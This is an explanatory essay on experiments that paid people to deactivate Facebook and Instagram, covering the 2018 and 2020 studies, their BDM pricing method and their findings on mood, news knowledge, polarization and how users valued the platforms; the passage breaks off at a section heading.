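# Social media deactivation experiments and the gap between continued use and welfare

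## What continued use is taken to show, and how paying people to quit tests it

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users of a social media platform to switch off their accounts for a set period and compare them with users who keep theirs. Researchers have run such experiments since the late 2010s, including a large one on Facebook in 2018. They have tracked participants' mood, knowledge of the news, later use of the platform and the price they put on access to it.

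The studies bear on the common inference that a product must be good for people if they keep coming back to it. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, list daily active users among the goals that platforms set for a team or the whole company. A company that sells advertising has reason to count returning users whether or not they benefit from returning. But some companies also conclude that returning users do benefit, and OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats return visits as a sign that people find the chatbot useful.

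Economists make a general version of this inference. A person's revealed preferences are the tastes that would explain her choices, and her normative preferences are her actual interests. Economists usually assume that the two are identical, as Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) point out in *How are Preferences Revealed?*. They have decent reasons to, since choices have real consequences for the chooser and survey answers mostly don't, and economists have long trusted choices more for that reason. In easy cases the assumption is plainly right. A child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla likes chocolate better, and nobody is in a position to correct her. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes a firm consensus that lasted until behavioural economics took off in the 1980s and 1990s, when researchers found that people's choices contradict one another in systematic ways.

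### The inference in four premises

For a product like Facebook the inference runs as follows.

1. People return to what they want. Evidence that they come back without deciding to, out of inertia or because of a default setting, would undermine this.
2. What they want matches what they would choose on reflection. The evidence against it would be people who use the product more than they had planned to, or who seek help in using it less.
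3. They predict correctly how life without the product would be. This fails if people who spend time without it then revise what they think it is worth to them.
4. Their choice does not depend on everyone else using it. Users who would prefer the product to vanish for everybody, themselves included, would count against this one.

On this argument, retention shows that the product benefits its users. If a premise is false, the product isn't necessarily harmful and may still benefit them, but showing that it does requires other evidence.

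Defaults are so strong that Premise 1, which looks almost trivial, needs examining. Beshears and colleagues cite four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan. When new staff had to sign up, between 25 and 43 percent were in the plan six months after hiring. When the employer enrolled them and let them opt out, 86 to 96 percent were. Few people's wish to save can have depended on the default. An installed app that sends notifications has a little of the same effect, though people still have to open it, whereas staying in a retirement plan requires no action.

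For premise 2, Beshears and colleagues work through a small model. Suppose a person counts every cost or benefit that lies in the future at half its size. Now apply their numbers to an evening on an app: going to bed costs her 4 units of pleasure tonight and brings her 6 tomorrow. At noon both are in the future, so she weighs half of 6 against half of 4, comes out at +1, and plans an early night. At eleven o'clock the 4 is immediate and counts in full, while the 6 still counts half. That makes 3 − 4 = −1, and she keeps scrolling. She has revealed two opposite preferences about the same hour, and a log of her visits contains only the second. (Cigarettes have excellent retention, yet 70 percent of American smokers in the figures that Beshears and colleagues cite wanted to quit.)

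Experience often corrects the mistaken predictions that premise 3 rules out. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each fee makes the next less likely. Beshears and colleagues therefore give more weight to the choices of experienced people. Social media users may have years of experience with the product, which seems to count in its favour, but someone who has not been off Facebook since she was fifteen has had no recent feedback about life without it. A deactivation experiment provides that feedback.

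Premise 4 is a different kind of assumption, and it does not correspond to any of the five causes of error that Beshears and colleagues list (passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing and choices spread over time). A user can be patient, well informed and right about herself, and still use an app only because her friends do. Using it is a good choice given what they do, but it is poor evidence of whether she and her friends are better off because the app exists.

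### One user, five measures

A woman might open a photo-sharing app every day, ask for $60 to give it up for a month, and say afterwards that the month off was good for her.

A user's daily visits count as retention, which Cunningham and colleagues define as a user-by-user measure of the active choice to use the platform. Engagement is what she does once she is there, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching video. The two can move in opposite directions. When YouTube began to optimize for watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. Engagement is also weaker evidence of value than retention. As Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) note in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, a user might reply to a post because it made her angry or watch a video out of temptation.

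The $60 is her willingness to accept, or WTA: the smallest payment she would accept to give up the app for that month. She would probably pay less than that to keep the app, since people tend to ask more for what they already have than they would pay to get it. Economists use WTA to estimate consumer surplus, the value that users get from a product beyond what they pay. For a free app with a million users like her, the estimate would be $60 million a month. This estimate treats her price as a measure of her benefit, so it depends on premises 2 and 3. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) warn in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, their paper on the 2018 Facebook experiment, that it could overstate the surplus if users do not understand how social media might be addictive or make them unhappy.

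Subjective well-being means people's own reports of how their lives are going and how they feel. The OECD (2025), in its guidelines for statistical offices, divides it into life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life), affect (feelings, usually at a particular time) and eudaimonia (the sense that what one does is worthwhile). Deactivation experiments mostly cover the first two, with questions on happiness, life satisfaction, loneliness, depression and anxiety. The OECD also treats subjective well-being as only one component of well-being, alongside others such as health, knowledge and social connections, so a person who feels calmer after a month off social media but has lost touch with a cousin is not necessarily better off.

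Considered welfare is how well off she would judge herself to be if she were informed and had reflected. The inference from retention is ultimately about considered welfare, which no instrument measures directly. Beshears and colleagues would assess it using several kinds of evidence, giving extra weight to choices people make after experience and some weight to what people report about their own interests. Her remark about the month off does well by that standard because she was reporting on her own interests after trying the alternative. But she had nothing at stake in what she said, had just been paid to quit, and may like to think the month was well spent.

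Her price and her remark don't necessarily conflict. She named the price before the month and made the remark after it, so she may have learned something during the month. Or the app may give her things she values that a mood questionnaire doesn't measure.

### How a deactivation experiment works

Researchers recruit users, preferably without revealing the subject, because an advertisement for a month off Facebook would attract people who already want to leave. Allcott and colleagues, for example, advertised a study of "internet browsing". Participants complete a survey about their mood, habits and knowledge, then state their WTA. The researchers offer a randomly chosen group money to quit, and check during the study that their accounts stay off, for example by testing whether a public profile page still loads. At the end, both groups answer the same survey questions again. Because the offer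 was assigned at random, researchers can attribute a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance to the offer, and so to quitting.

Allcott and colleagues had all participants deactivate their accounts for 24 hours, whether or not they would get an offer. The researchers could therefore ask how much money participants would need to stay off for four weeks instead of one day, which kept the nuisance of deactivating an account out of the answers.

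Participants who stop using Facebook spend the time on something else, such as watching television, seeing friends or using another app. The experiment therefore compares Facebook with whatever they do instead, and dull alternatives will make even a mediocre app look good.

### Getting an honest price

If researchers paid whatever sum a participant named, our user would gain by asking for $200. The method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964 (BDM for short) removes this incentive by basing any payment on a random offer instead of the sum she names. She states $60, and a computer then generates the offer. If the offer is $80, she quits for the month and collects $80. If it is $40, she keeps the app and gets no payment for quitting.

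Suppose that $60 really is her limit. Compared with simply keeping the app, she would do as follows:

| She states | The offer is $40 | The offer is $80 |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | quits, $20 worse off | quits, $20 better off |
| $60 | keeps the app, no change | quits, $20 better off |
| $100 | keeps the app, no change | keeps the app, no change |

If she understates her price, she may have to quit for too little, and if she overstates it, she may miss a deal she would have liked. At every other offer, lying makes no difference. She is therefore never worse off telling the truth and sometimes better off, so game theorists call truth-telling a dominant strategy.

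Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, explains this more simply with a long list of questions: would you rather keep the app or have $1, keep the app or have $2, and so on. The researcher picks one line at random and carries out the answer. Nobody has a reason to lie on any line, because that line may be the one that counts. Naming $60 answers the whole list at once, by choosing the app over any smaller amount and the money over the app for any larger one. The argument's only assumption about how people handle risk is that they never pick a gamble that is worse than another whichever line comes up.

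A participant could understate her price and lose nothing, because she could ignore a low offer and stay on the app. Allcott and colleagues closed this loophole by making a separate $15 completion payment depend on following through.

People do not always answer as the theory predicts. The highest possible offer should not affect their answers, but Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick (2026), in *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation*, report that average WTA rose as they raised that maximum, even though they had fixed the item's value to participants. Allcott and colleagues did not reveal their range of offers, partly because of this concern. Understanding the mechanism helps, and Parkhurst and Nowell (2014), in *The Role of Confidence in Truthful Revelation of Private Values*, found that more confident participants chose the truthful answer more often. A dollar figure from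 BDM is best read as a rough estimate, but a difference between two groups who answered the same question in the same way is more reliable, because much of the distortion should be common to both.

### Reading the results

Most of the outcomes have no natural unit, so researchers state effects in standard deviations (SD), as a fraction of the ordinary spread between people on the same measure. In a 2018 experiment, quitting lowered scores on a news quiz by 0.12 SD, or 0.14 of a question out of ten. On a bell-shaped measure, a gain of 0.1 SD would lift someone from the middle to about the 54th percentile. That is a small change for one person, but a small average can also result from a large change for a few people and none for the rest.

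Effects of this size are hard to detect. A simple comparison needs about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 SD, and about 6,300 for an effect of 0.05 SD, although a good baseline survey reduces these numbers. Cunningham and colleagues report that when platforms only change how they rank posts, well-being typically moves by less than 0.05 SD, so a platform's own tests can easily miss a change in how its users feel.

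Some participants also fail to stay off, deliberately or not. In the 2018 experiment, the accounts of people who had taken the offer were deactivated in 90 percent of checks, compared with 2 percent in the comparison group. The researchers correct for this by dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in deactivation rates, which here is 0.88. A raw difference of 0.088 SD would then become an effect of 0.10 SD for a full period off.

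The results describe only people who would quit for the price offered. If BDM offers were spread evenly between $0 and $170, people who cared little for Facebook would quit far more often than people who cared a lot, so quitters and non-quitters would differ from the start. Allcott and colleagues therefore offered almost everyone either $102 or $0, and drew a random price for only about 0.2 percent of participants, which was enough to give people a reason to answer honestly. They then compared only people whose WTA was below $102. Our user belongs in that comparison whichever offer she gets. A man who wants $250 does not, because neither offer would make him quit, so the experiment cannot measure how a month off would affect him. In 2018, about 39 percent of participants were in his position. The design cannot show whether they had the most to lose by quitting or were the most hooked and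 had the most to gain.

Participants who quit do so while nearly all of their friends stay. Allcott and colleagues therefore call their estimates most relevant to individuals who decide on their own how much to use Facebook, and expect different effects if a large share of users left together. Paying scattered individuals to quit can test whether they correctly predicted how a month without Facebook would affect them. To test premise 4, researchers have to ask people what they would want if everyone else quit too.

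## The 2018 Facebook experiment

In October 2018 Allcott and colleagues offered several hundred Americans $102 each to stay off Facebook until just after the midterm elections on November 6. Their paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Most earlier randomized studies of Facebook were small and looked at only one or two outcomes. This one measured the same people's mood, knowledge, later use, and the payment they would require to stay off Facebook. The measures agreed only in part. People who quit felt slightly better, mostly said the month had been good for them, and used Facebook less afterwards, but they still wanted a substantial sum to give it up for another month.

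### Who took part and what they gave up

Between September 24 and October 3, about 1.9 million Facebook users saw an advertisement that promised "an easy $30 in electronic gift cards", and 32,201 of them clicked on it. Allcott and colleagues accepted American adults who reported spending more than 15 minutes a day on Facebook and no more than ten hours. They later dropped about a thousand people who had supplied a faulty profile address or careless answers. On October 11 the 2,743 people still in the study named their price for four weeks off, and 61 percent of them asked for less than $102. The results on mood, knowledge and later use all come from this group: 580 people who got the $102 offer, and 1,081 who got an offer of $0 and could return to Facebook after the 24-hour break that everyone took. (The researchers chose the odd figure of $102 because a pilot study had shown that many people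 name exactly $100, and an offer just above that brings all of them in.)

Participants who deactivated their accounts could still use Messenger, Facebook's chat service, and would find their profiles and friend lists unchanged when they came back. Facebook reactivated an account as soon as its owner logged in or used a Facebook login to sign in to another app. The researchers' software checked each deactivated profile about four times a day and emailed anyone whose page had reappeared. Most of the lapses came from a small number of people who had changed their minds. Only 24 of the 1,661 participants failed to finish the final survey on November 8, so dropouts can hardly explain the results.

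On October 12, before the two groups could begin to differ, the researchers filed a plan that listed their outcomes and statistical methods. The study had dozens of outcomes, and researchers who choose which ones to report after seeing the results can nearly always find an apparent effect. Allcott and colleagues list twelve earlier randomized studies of Facebook, none of which had such a plan. The study closest to theirs, by Roberto Mosquera and colleagues, had 151 people in its main analysis.

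The participants differed from typical users. Some 52 percent were under 30, against 26 percent of American adults with Facebook accounts, and 51 percent had finished college, against 33 percent. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by three to one. Participants estimated that they had been spending about 75 minutes a day on Facebook, compared with about 45 for the average user. Allcott and colleagues compared the effects of quitting on over-represented and under-represented groups and found no systematic difference. They also compared people who had named higher and lower prices within the under-$102 group, and only the effect on political polarization clearly differed. This hints that the 39 percent who wanted $102 or more might have reacted in much the same way, but it requires extrapolating from someone who wanted $80 to someone who wanted $500.

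### Where the hour went

The comparison group reported just under 60 minutes a day on Facebook over the four weeks, so quitting freed up about an hour a day. Quitters also reported spending less time on other social media (down 0.27 SD) and on the rest of the internet (down 0.14 SD). If they had moved the hour to Instagram or Twitter instead, the experiment would mostly have compared one feed with another. People who aren't checking Facebook have one less reason to pick up their phones, and they don't follow its links to other sites. Some of the drop may come from the experiment itself, though, because the researchers had warned participants that signing in to another app through Facebook would reactivate their accounts. The only direct measure of a rival platform points weakly the other way, since quitters tweeted somewhat more among the 433 participants with usable Twitter data, but that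 difference could be due to chance.

During the month, people who quit Facebook spent more time watching television alone (up 0.17 SD), on other solitary activities such as cooking, reading or exercise (up 0.25 SD), and with friends and family (up 0.16 SD). The survey asked whether they had done more or less of each than was typical for them, on a five-point scale, so the results don't show how many of the 60 minutes went to each. They also ticked slightly more items on a list of eight offline activities, mainly dinners out, meetings with friends and visits to parents. Yet when given one minute to list the friends they had met in the past week, they named no more than the comparison group did.

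### A small gain in mood

Allcott and colleagues combined ten measures of subjective well-being into one index, giving less weight to measures that largely duplicate one another. Deactivating Facebook raised the index by 0.09 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.04, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.17.

| Measure | Effect of quitting | In the survey's own units |
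|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, past four weeks | up 0.12 SD | 0.56 points on a scale from 3 to 21 |
| Anxiety, past four weeks | down 0.10 SD | 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4 |
| Depression, past four weeks | down 0.09 SD | 0.08 points on a scale from 1 to 4 |
| Happiness, past four weeks | up 0.08 SD | 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| Loneliness, past four weeks | down 0.03 SD, not significant | 0.05 points on a scale from 3 to 9 |
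| Happiness right now, by text message | up 0.06 SD, not significant | 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 10 |
| Loneliness right now, by text message | down 0.01 SD, not significant | 0.01 points on a scale from 1 to 10 |

The top four results stay at or close to the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. But the researchers also texted participants every day for the month to ask how happy or lonely they felt at that moment, or what emotion they had just felt, and none of these answers differed reliably between the groups. Quitters may not have felt much better from day to day, and may have rated the month favorably in retrospect because they believed that a break from Facebook ought to help. The texts don't contradict the surveys, though, because the estimate for momentary happiness is compatible with an effect of 0.09 SD as well as with none.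 They do make a steadily growing benefit unlikely, since the estimates did not grow over the four weeks and were, if anything, largest in the first.

The researchers estimate that the 0.09 SD effect is 25 to 40 percent as large as the effects of self-help therapy, group training and individual therapy, and that it equals the difference in well-being associated with about $30,000 of extra annual income. The income comparison makes the effect seem larger than it is, because richer participants in this sample were only slightly happier than poorer ones, so even a tiny change in well-being corresponds to a large difference in income.

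It is more useful to compare this effect with the surveys that first alarmed people about social media, many of which simply correlated use with well-being. Allcott and colleagues did the same with their participants' answers from before the experiment. An average day's Facebook use was associated with well-being about 0.23 SD lower, a difference more than twice as large as the effect of quitting. Adjusting for characteristics such as income, education and age narrowed the gap but did not close it. Lonely or depressed people may spend more time on Facebook, which would produce a correlation even if Facebook had no effect on them. Years of use could also do harm that a month off cannot undo, but the researchers doubt this because responses to the text messages showed no trend.

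Participants' experiences varied widely around the average. One told interviewers they had been "way less stressed" and had not missed Facebook at all. Another, a self-described introvert who spent a lot of time alone, had felt cut off from people. The statistics are weak evidence against generalizing from the introvert, because quitting improved mood less among people who already had busy offline social lives or were happier to begin with. If this pattern is real, Facebook reduces well-being most among people who already have the least of it. But the researchers ran 78 tests of this type, and about four would look significant by chance alone. They also did not find the difference that earlier work had led them to expect between active users, who post and comment, and passive users, who scroll.

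### Less informed and less polarized

The clearest downside of quitting was that people followed the news less. The comparison group spent 52 minutes a day on news, and quitters spent eight minutes less. They did not make up the difference with newspapers, radio or television, and they reported following politics less closely. Their scores on the news quiz fell slightly, while the index of news knowledge fell by 0.19 SD. The index fell more than the quiz scores because it also counts attention to the news. Following politics less for a month may be a loss, but it does not necessarily make someone much less informed.

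The quiz asked people to mark statements from recent news as true, false or unsure. People who had deactivated Facebook were less likely to know, for example, that Attorney General Jeff Sessions had resigned at President Trump's request. They were no better at spotting five fabricated stories that had circulated widely, and if anything were more likely to answer "unsure" instead of "false". Facebook users had probably seen some of those stories on the site, but they may have seen the corrections there too.

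Political polarization, meaning how far apart supporters of the two parties are, fell by 0.16 SD on an index of seven measures. Much of this drop comes from one measure, the difference between how often people saw news that helped them understand their own party's point of view and how often they saw such news about the other party. That difference shrank by 0.20 SD, as it probably would for anyone who saw less political news about both parties. Without this measure, the effect on the index is 0.07 SD and not clearly distinguishable from chance.

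Democrats and Republicans were also closer together on policy issues among quitters. Across nine issues, including immigration, gun laws and free trade, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was 1.47 SD in the comparison group and 1.35 SD among quitters, or about 8 percent smaller. Quitters did not become significantly warmer towards the other party, and voting records show no detectable effect on turnout. Allcott and colleagues note that the 0.16 SD drop in their polarization index is about 42 percent of the rise in American polarization between 1996 and 2016, as Levi Boxell calculated it with a different index. They add that this does not mean Facebook caused 42 percent of the rise, since a month's break before an election is weak evidence about the effect of fifteen years of use across a whole country.

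These results both support and weaken the case for inferring welfare from retention. News is a benefit that users would lose by leaving. Polarization, if it is a harm, falls largely on other people, so a user has little reason to count it when deciding whether to open the app.

### After the month was over

A month away from Facebook reduced how much people wanted to use it, which should not happen if people return because they judge its value correctly. In the final survey, the comparison group planned to cut its Facebook use by 22 percent, and quitters planned to cut theirs by 21 percentage points more. In early December, almost four weeks after the experiment ended, quitters reported using Facebook's phone app for 11 or 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group's 53 minutes, a reduction of about 22 percent.

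Those minutes are mostly participants' own guesses. The researchers asked iPhone owners to copy the figure their phones had recorded, and among the 526 who did, the reduction was only 3.4 minutes, or 8 percent, which could be due to chance. A true reduction of 22 percent among iPhone owners is only just consistent with these data. iPhone owners may have behaved differently from everyone else, or quitters who had planned to cut down may have reported the minutes they had intended. Either way, the 22 percent figure is the weakest of the results on later use.

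The stronger evidence comes from observed behavior, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory. One week after the experiment ended, 11 percent of quitters had their accounts deactivated, compared with 3 percent of the comparison group. Eight weeks later, the figures were 5 percent and 2.5 percent. Quitters were also about 4 percentage points more likely to click on an email about tools for limiting social media use, on a base of 9 percent. So a month off reduced demand, though nearly all the quitters came back.

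Many of those who came back said they used Facebook differently. When the researchers asked how their Facebook use had changed, 19 percent of the comparison group wrote some version of "not changed", but only 7 percent of quitters did. Some had removed the app from their phones and now used Facebook only on a computer. Others skipped the news feed and went straight to their groups. A retention figure would not reflect these changes, because a person counts as a returning user whether she checks one group every evening or scrolls for an hour.

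About 80 percent of quitters said that deactivation had been good for them, and the most common answer was the most favourable one on the scale. Quitters rated their month off at 2.3 on average, where 5 was the best possible rating, and the comparison group rated its single day off at 1.9. One day is too short to have changed many people's lives, so some of the approval probably reflects a general belief that breaks from Facebook are healthy.

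Other answers were less favorable to the break. Quitters were more likely than the comparison group to say that Facebook helps people follow the news, and that people would miss it if they used it less. The two groups' average answers on whether Facebook was good or bad for them were nearly identical. It is odd that quitters approved of a month without Facebook but did not think worse of it. They may have felt that Facebook was good but that they had been using it too much, which would fit their decision to cut down instead of leaving.

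### How far to trust the answers

Participants who guess what researchers hope to find may give answers that support it, a problem psychologists call experimenter demand. Allcott and colleagues hid the subject during recruitment, but participants who were paid $102 to leave Facebook could tell what the study was about. In the final survey, the researchers therefore asked participants whether they thought the research team had an agenda. About 62 percent of each group said no or weren't sure, and 35 percent thought the researchers wanted to show that Facebook is bad for people. The effects of quitting were no larger among that 35 percent, which suggests that quitters weren't answering to please the researchers.

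The researchers call this test only suggestive, which seems right. It can't detect participants who hid their suspicion, and it splits a sample that was already barely large enough. About 570 people suspected an anti-Facebook agenda, too few to show reliably whether a 0.09 SD gain in mood occurred only among them. There is also some evidence that participants shaded their answers when they knew which answer was respectable. Among those whom the researchers could match to a single voter record, 43 percent of the people with no recorded vote in the midterms said that they had voted. Such misreporting could affect the gain in mood, which was measured entirely by self-report, but not the delays in reactivating accounts.

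Allcott and colleagues also note that the effects might differ outside an election season. They add that people who stayed away longer might find other sources of news and recover what they had lost, while their mood could improve or worsen.

### What four weeks are worth

All 2,743 participants said how much they would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for the month, including those whose price was too high for them to count in the results so far. The median was $100, and almost 20 percent asked for more than $500. With answers above $1,000 counted as $1,000, the mean was $203, or $180 after the researchers weighted the sample to resemble American Facebook users. Multiplying $180 by 172 million users gives $31 billion of consumer surplus for 27 days of Facebook (four weeks minus the one day that all participants gave up anyway).

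Most other estimates that the researchers cite are lower. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for example, found an average of $48 for a month in a nationally weighted panel. Part of the difference may be due to enforcement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues told participants that one in 200 would have to carry out their choice, but only one of the ten people selected gave permission for a check. People who doubt that anyone will make them stop using Facebook can name a low price for doing so, whereas the 2018 participants knew that the researchers were monitoring their profile pages. But the 2018 prices may also include compensation for nuisances that have little to do with Facebook's value, such as being unable to use a Facebook login on other sites.

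All of these figures depend on premise 3 of the inference from retention, that people know what Facebook is worth to them. The researchers could test this premise because they asked participants for a price three times.

### Three prices and one subtraction

1. On October 11, participants stated their price for weeks 1 to 4, the period of the experiment itself.
2. Minutes later, after learning whether their offer was $102 or $0, they stated their price for weeks 5 to 8.
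3. On November 8, when one group had spent four weeks off Facebook and the other had not, they stated their price for weeks 5 to 8 again.

To keep people honest both times, the researchers told them that a coin flip would decide whether their October or November answer for weeks 5 to 8 counted. Both answers concern the same four weeks, so if a quitter's price falls, she may have discovered that she needs Facebook less than she had thought. But prices can also change for other reasons. Weeks 5 to 8 included Thanksgiving, and some participants wrote that they were less willing to be off Facebook over the holiday, which they may not have considered in October. The comparison group faced the same holiday, so the researchers can remove its effect by subtracting that group's change in price from the quitters' change, a method called difference in differences.

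Allcott and colleagues set out the logic in a small model in the January 2019 first version of their paper. In simplified form, let V be the actual value of Facebook in weeks 5 to 8 to the comparison group, and V′ its value to quitters, for whom those weeks would be a second month away. Let m be the amount by which current users overestimate that value, and t any change in circumstances that nobody foresaw. The terms a and a′, which are not in the model, stand for whatever seeing a $102 offer added to quitters' answers in October and November, respectively.

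| | October price | November price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | V + m | V + m + t | t |
| Quitters | V′ + m + a | V′ + t + a′ | t − m + (a′ − a) |

Subtracting the comparison group's change from the quitters' change cancels V, V′ and the effect of Thanksgiving, leaving −m + (a′ − a). If the $102 offer influenced quitters equally on both dates, a′ − a is zero and the result is −m, where m is the size of the mistake that a month away from Facebook corrected.

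Between October and November, the comparison group's price rose and the quitters' price fell. The difference was $14.36 with answers capped at $170, the highest offer the researchers could have made. With answers capped at $1,000 it was $18.22, a much less precise figure because a few very high answers can move it. Quitters' average October prices for weeks 5 to 8 were $103 and $135 under the two caps, so the difference was about 14 percent of the October price in both cases. Because this was a change from what people had themselves predicted, a habit whose effects they foresaw can't explain it, and at least part of it must have surprised them.

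The $102 offer complicates the comparison. After learning that they would receive this amount for one month, quitters asked for $60 to $90 more than the comparison group to give up the next month, depending on the cap. Some of this difference reflected real reluctance, as participants explained that eight weeks away would require much more elaborate arrangements with friends, colleagues and classmates than four. But their written answers also suggested anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen.

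Anchoring does not bias the dollar figure if it is equally strong in October and November. If it weakened between the two, quitters' prices would have dropped even if they valued Facebook as much as before. Suppose the offer added $30 to their answers in October and $26 in November. Then $4 of the $14 drop would come from weaker anchoring to the $102 offer, and only $10 from a change in how they valued Facebook. For this reason, the researchers regard their estimate as, if anything, too high. They had considered asking for the October price before revealing the offer, but then the anchor would have affected only the November answer and produced a false effect.

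The percentage could also understate the fall. It divides the fall by the quitters' October price, and if the anchor inflated that price, the divisor should be smaller and the percentage larger. The comparison group's October price for the same weeks was roughly $50 or less, and $14 is nearly 30 percent of $50. Using $50 overcorrects, since part of the quitters' higher price was genuine, but "14 percent" still looks less exact than it sounds.

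### One estimate, two abstracts

In the January 2019 abstract, Allcott and colleagues wrote that any such biases were "likely minor relative to the large consumer surplus that Facebook generates". In the published abstract, they instead concluded from the fall in valuations that traditional metrics "may overstate consumer surplus". The evidence had hardly changed between the two versions. In the early version, they also reported a fall of $14 to $18, which they put at 13 percent.

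The two statements are compatible, because taking 14 percent off $31 billion still leaves about $27 billion, an enormous sum for four weeks of one website. But the researchers came to put less weight on their own arithmetic. In the first version, they multiplied the monthly figure up to $420 billion a year and corrected it to about $365 billion. The revised paper has no corrected total, and in it Allcott and colleagues warn against annualizing such prices, because the value people put on a day of Facebook depends on how long the break is. They write that the results could confirm that Facebook is worth many billions to its users, or could show that prices which move so easily are a poor basis for such calculations.

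The more cautious wording is better, for a reason the abstracts don't mention. Only people who had asked for less than $102 spent the month off Facebook, so only they could revise their price based on that experience. They were 61 percent of the sample, but even if all of them had asked for the full $102, they would account for less than a third of the total value participants put on Facebook. Most of the $31 billion therefore comes from people whose prices the experiment never tested. Those prices may be accurate or may be further off than anyone else's.

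The calculation also leaves out the error of using Facebook more than intended. As Allcott and colleagues acknowledged in the first version, participants named a price for a future month, so their answers reflect what they wanted when planning ahead. Someone who intends to spend twenty minutes a day on Facebook but ends up spending an hour may put an accurate price on the twenty minutes. Her mistake would show up in her use of Facebook but not in the three prices.

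## Whether the gain in mood holds up

In the 2018 experiment, quitting Facebook improved mood by an estimated 0.09 SD, with a wide margin of error. A larger team that included two of the original researchers repeated the experiment before the 2020 presidential election, with about 20 times as many people, and added Instagram. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues report in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025) that mood improved by 0.060 SD among people who quit Facebook and by 0.041 SD among people who quit Instagram. So the gain from quitting Facebook held up in a far more precise study, but it was about two-thirds as large as the original estimate.

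### The 2020 election study

The experiment was part of a partnership between Meta, which owns both platforms, and outside academics who wanted to know how the platforms affected the election. Eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta. The academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* accepted the paper in 2025.

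In September 2020 Meta placed invitations at the top of the news feeds of 10.6 million American adults on Facebook and 2.6 million on Instagram. Unlike the 2018 recruits, people who clicked learned what the study was about. They could join if they were willing to quit for $25 a week, almost the same weekly rate as the $102 offer in 2018. After excluding people who used the platform for less than 15 minutes a day, the researchers had 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, less than one percent of those invited.

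The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27 percent of participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and everyone else $25 to do so for only the first of those weeks. They kept the six-week group small because the longer break was expensive. Some press reports have mistaken the 27 percent for an effect on mood. Since both groups quit for the first week, the experiment measures the effect of five further weeks on people who had all agreed to quit and gone through the nuisance of doing so.

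According to Meta's records, about 90 percent of the comparison group used the platform on a given day during those five weeks, compared with 15 to 20 percent of the deactivation group.

The final survey was mostly about politics, but it also asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers combined the three answers into one index.

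| Improvement from quitting | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.060 SD (p < 0.001) | 0.041 SD (p = 0.016) |
| Happier | 0.064 SD (p < 0.001) | 0.044 SD (p = 0.030) |
| Less depressed | 0.039 SD (p = 0.018) | 0.026 SD (p = 0.156) |
| Less anxious | 0.028 SD (p = 0.110) | 0.024 SD (p = 0.205) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if quitting had no effect. Chance is a poor explanation of the Facebook result. The margin of error is about 0.03 SD either way, so the true effect on these users is probably between 0.03 and 0.09 SD.

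The evidence for the Instagram result is weaker. The gain is probably real, but this study doesn't establish it. The study had 61 main outcomes, nearly all of them political, and the researchers had committed in advance to correcting for that number. The correction raises the p-value from 0.016 to 0.14. This means that if one accepted every result at least as strong as this one, about 14 percent of them would be false alarms, which is above the researchers' limit of 5 percent. But the corrected figure depends on what else the survey measured. If the researchers had asked the same people only about their mood, they would have reported the same answers as significant.

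By chance, the people who got the long break from Facebook were in a somewhat worse mood than the comparison group before the experiment began. The researchers adjusted for this, and leaving the adjustments out made little difference. The long-break group was also about two percentage points more likely to finish the final survey, and answered it earlier, while the election result was still uncertain. Under worst-case assumptions about who dropped out, the Facebook effect stays above zero, but the Instagram effect could be a slight loss of at most 0.025 SD.

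### From one app to another

Judging by their own reports, participants in 2018 seemed to spend most of the freed hour on offline activities. In 2020 the researchers paid participants for permission to track their phones and obtained usable records from more than a quarter of the sample.

Quitting Facebook reduced time on its app by 37 minutes a day, but total time on all apps fell by only about 9 minutes. Participants spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, including 4 minutes on Instagram and a few minutes each on Twitter, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and web browsers. Quitting Instagram reduced time on its app by 20 minutes a day and had no detectable effect on total app time.

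The time-use results count against the common explanation that social media makes people unhappy by crowding out time with others. The Instagram quitters gained no measurable time away from their phones, so they are unlikely to have felt better because they saw more of their friends. The Facebook quitters gained nine minutes, so time with others could explain some of their improvement. Allcott and colleagues conclude that most of the effect comes from differences between using Facebook or Instagram and using the apps that replaced them, but they cannot tell which differences matter. People may compare themselves with others less on YouTube, for instance, or find it less irritating.

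The tracking data also affect how to interpret the small gain. Suppose that, compared with an evening offline, Facebook lowered mood by 0.26 SD and every other feed lowered it by 0.20 SD. Someone who swapped Facebook for TikTok would gain 0.06 SD, and the experiment would miss the 0.20 SD harm common to both. The result would be the same if Facebook lowered mood by 0.06 SD and the other feeds had no effect. An experiment that takes away one app while people keep the rest can't distinguish these cases, so its results apply to Facebook and Instagram, not to social media as a whole.

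### Who gained most

The researchers had not planned in advance how to divide the sample when they analyzed mood, so they call their comparisons between groups exploratory.

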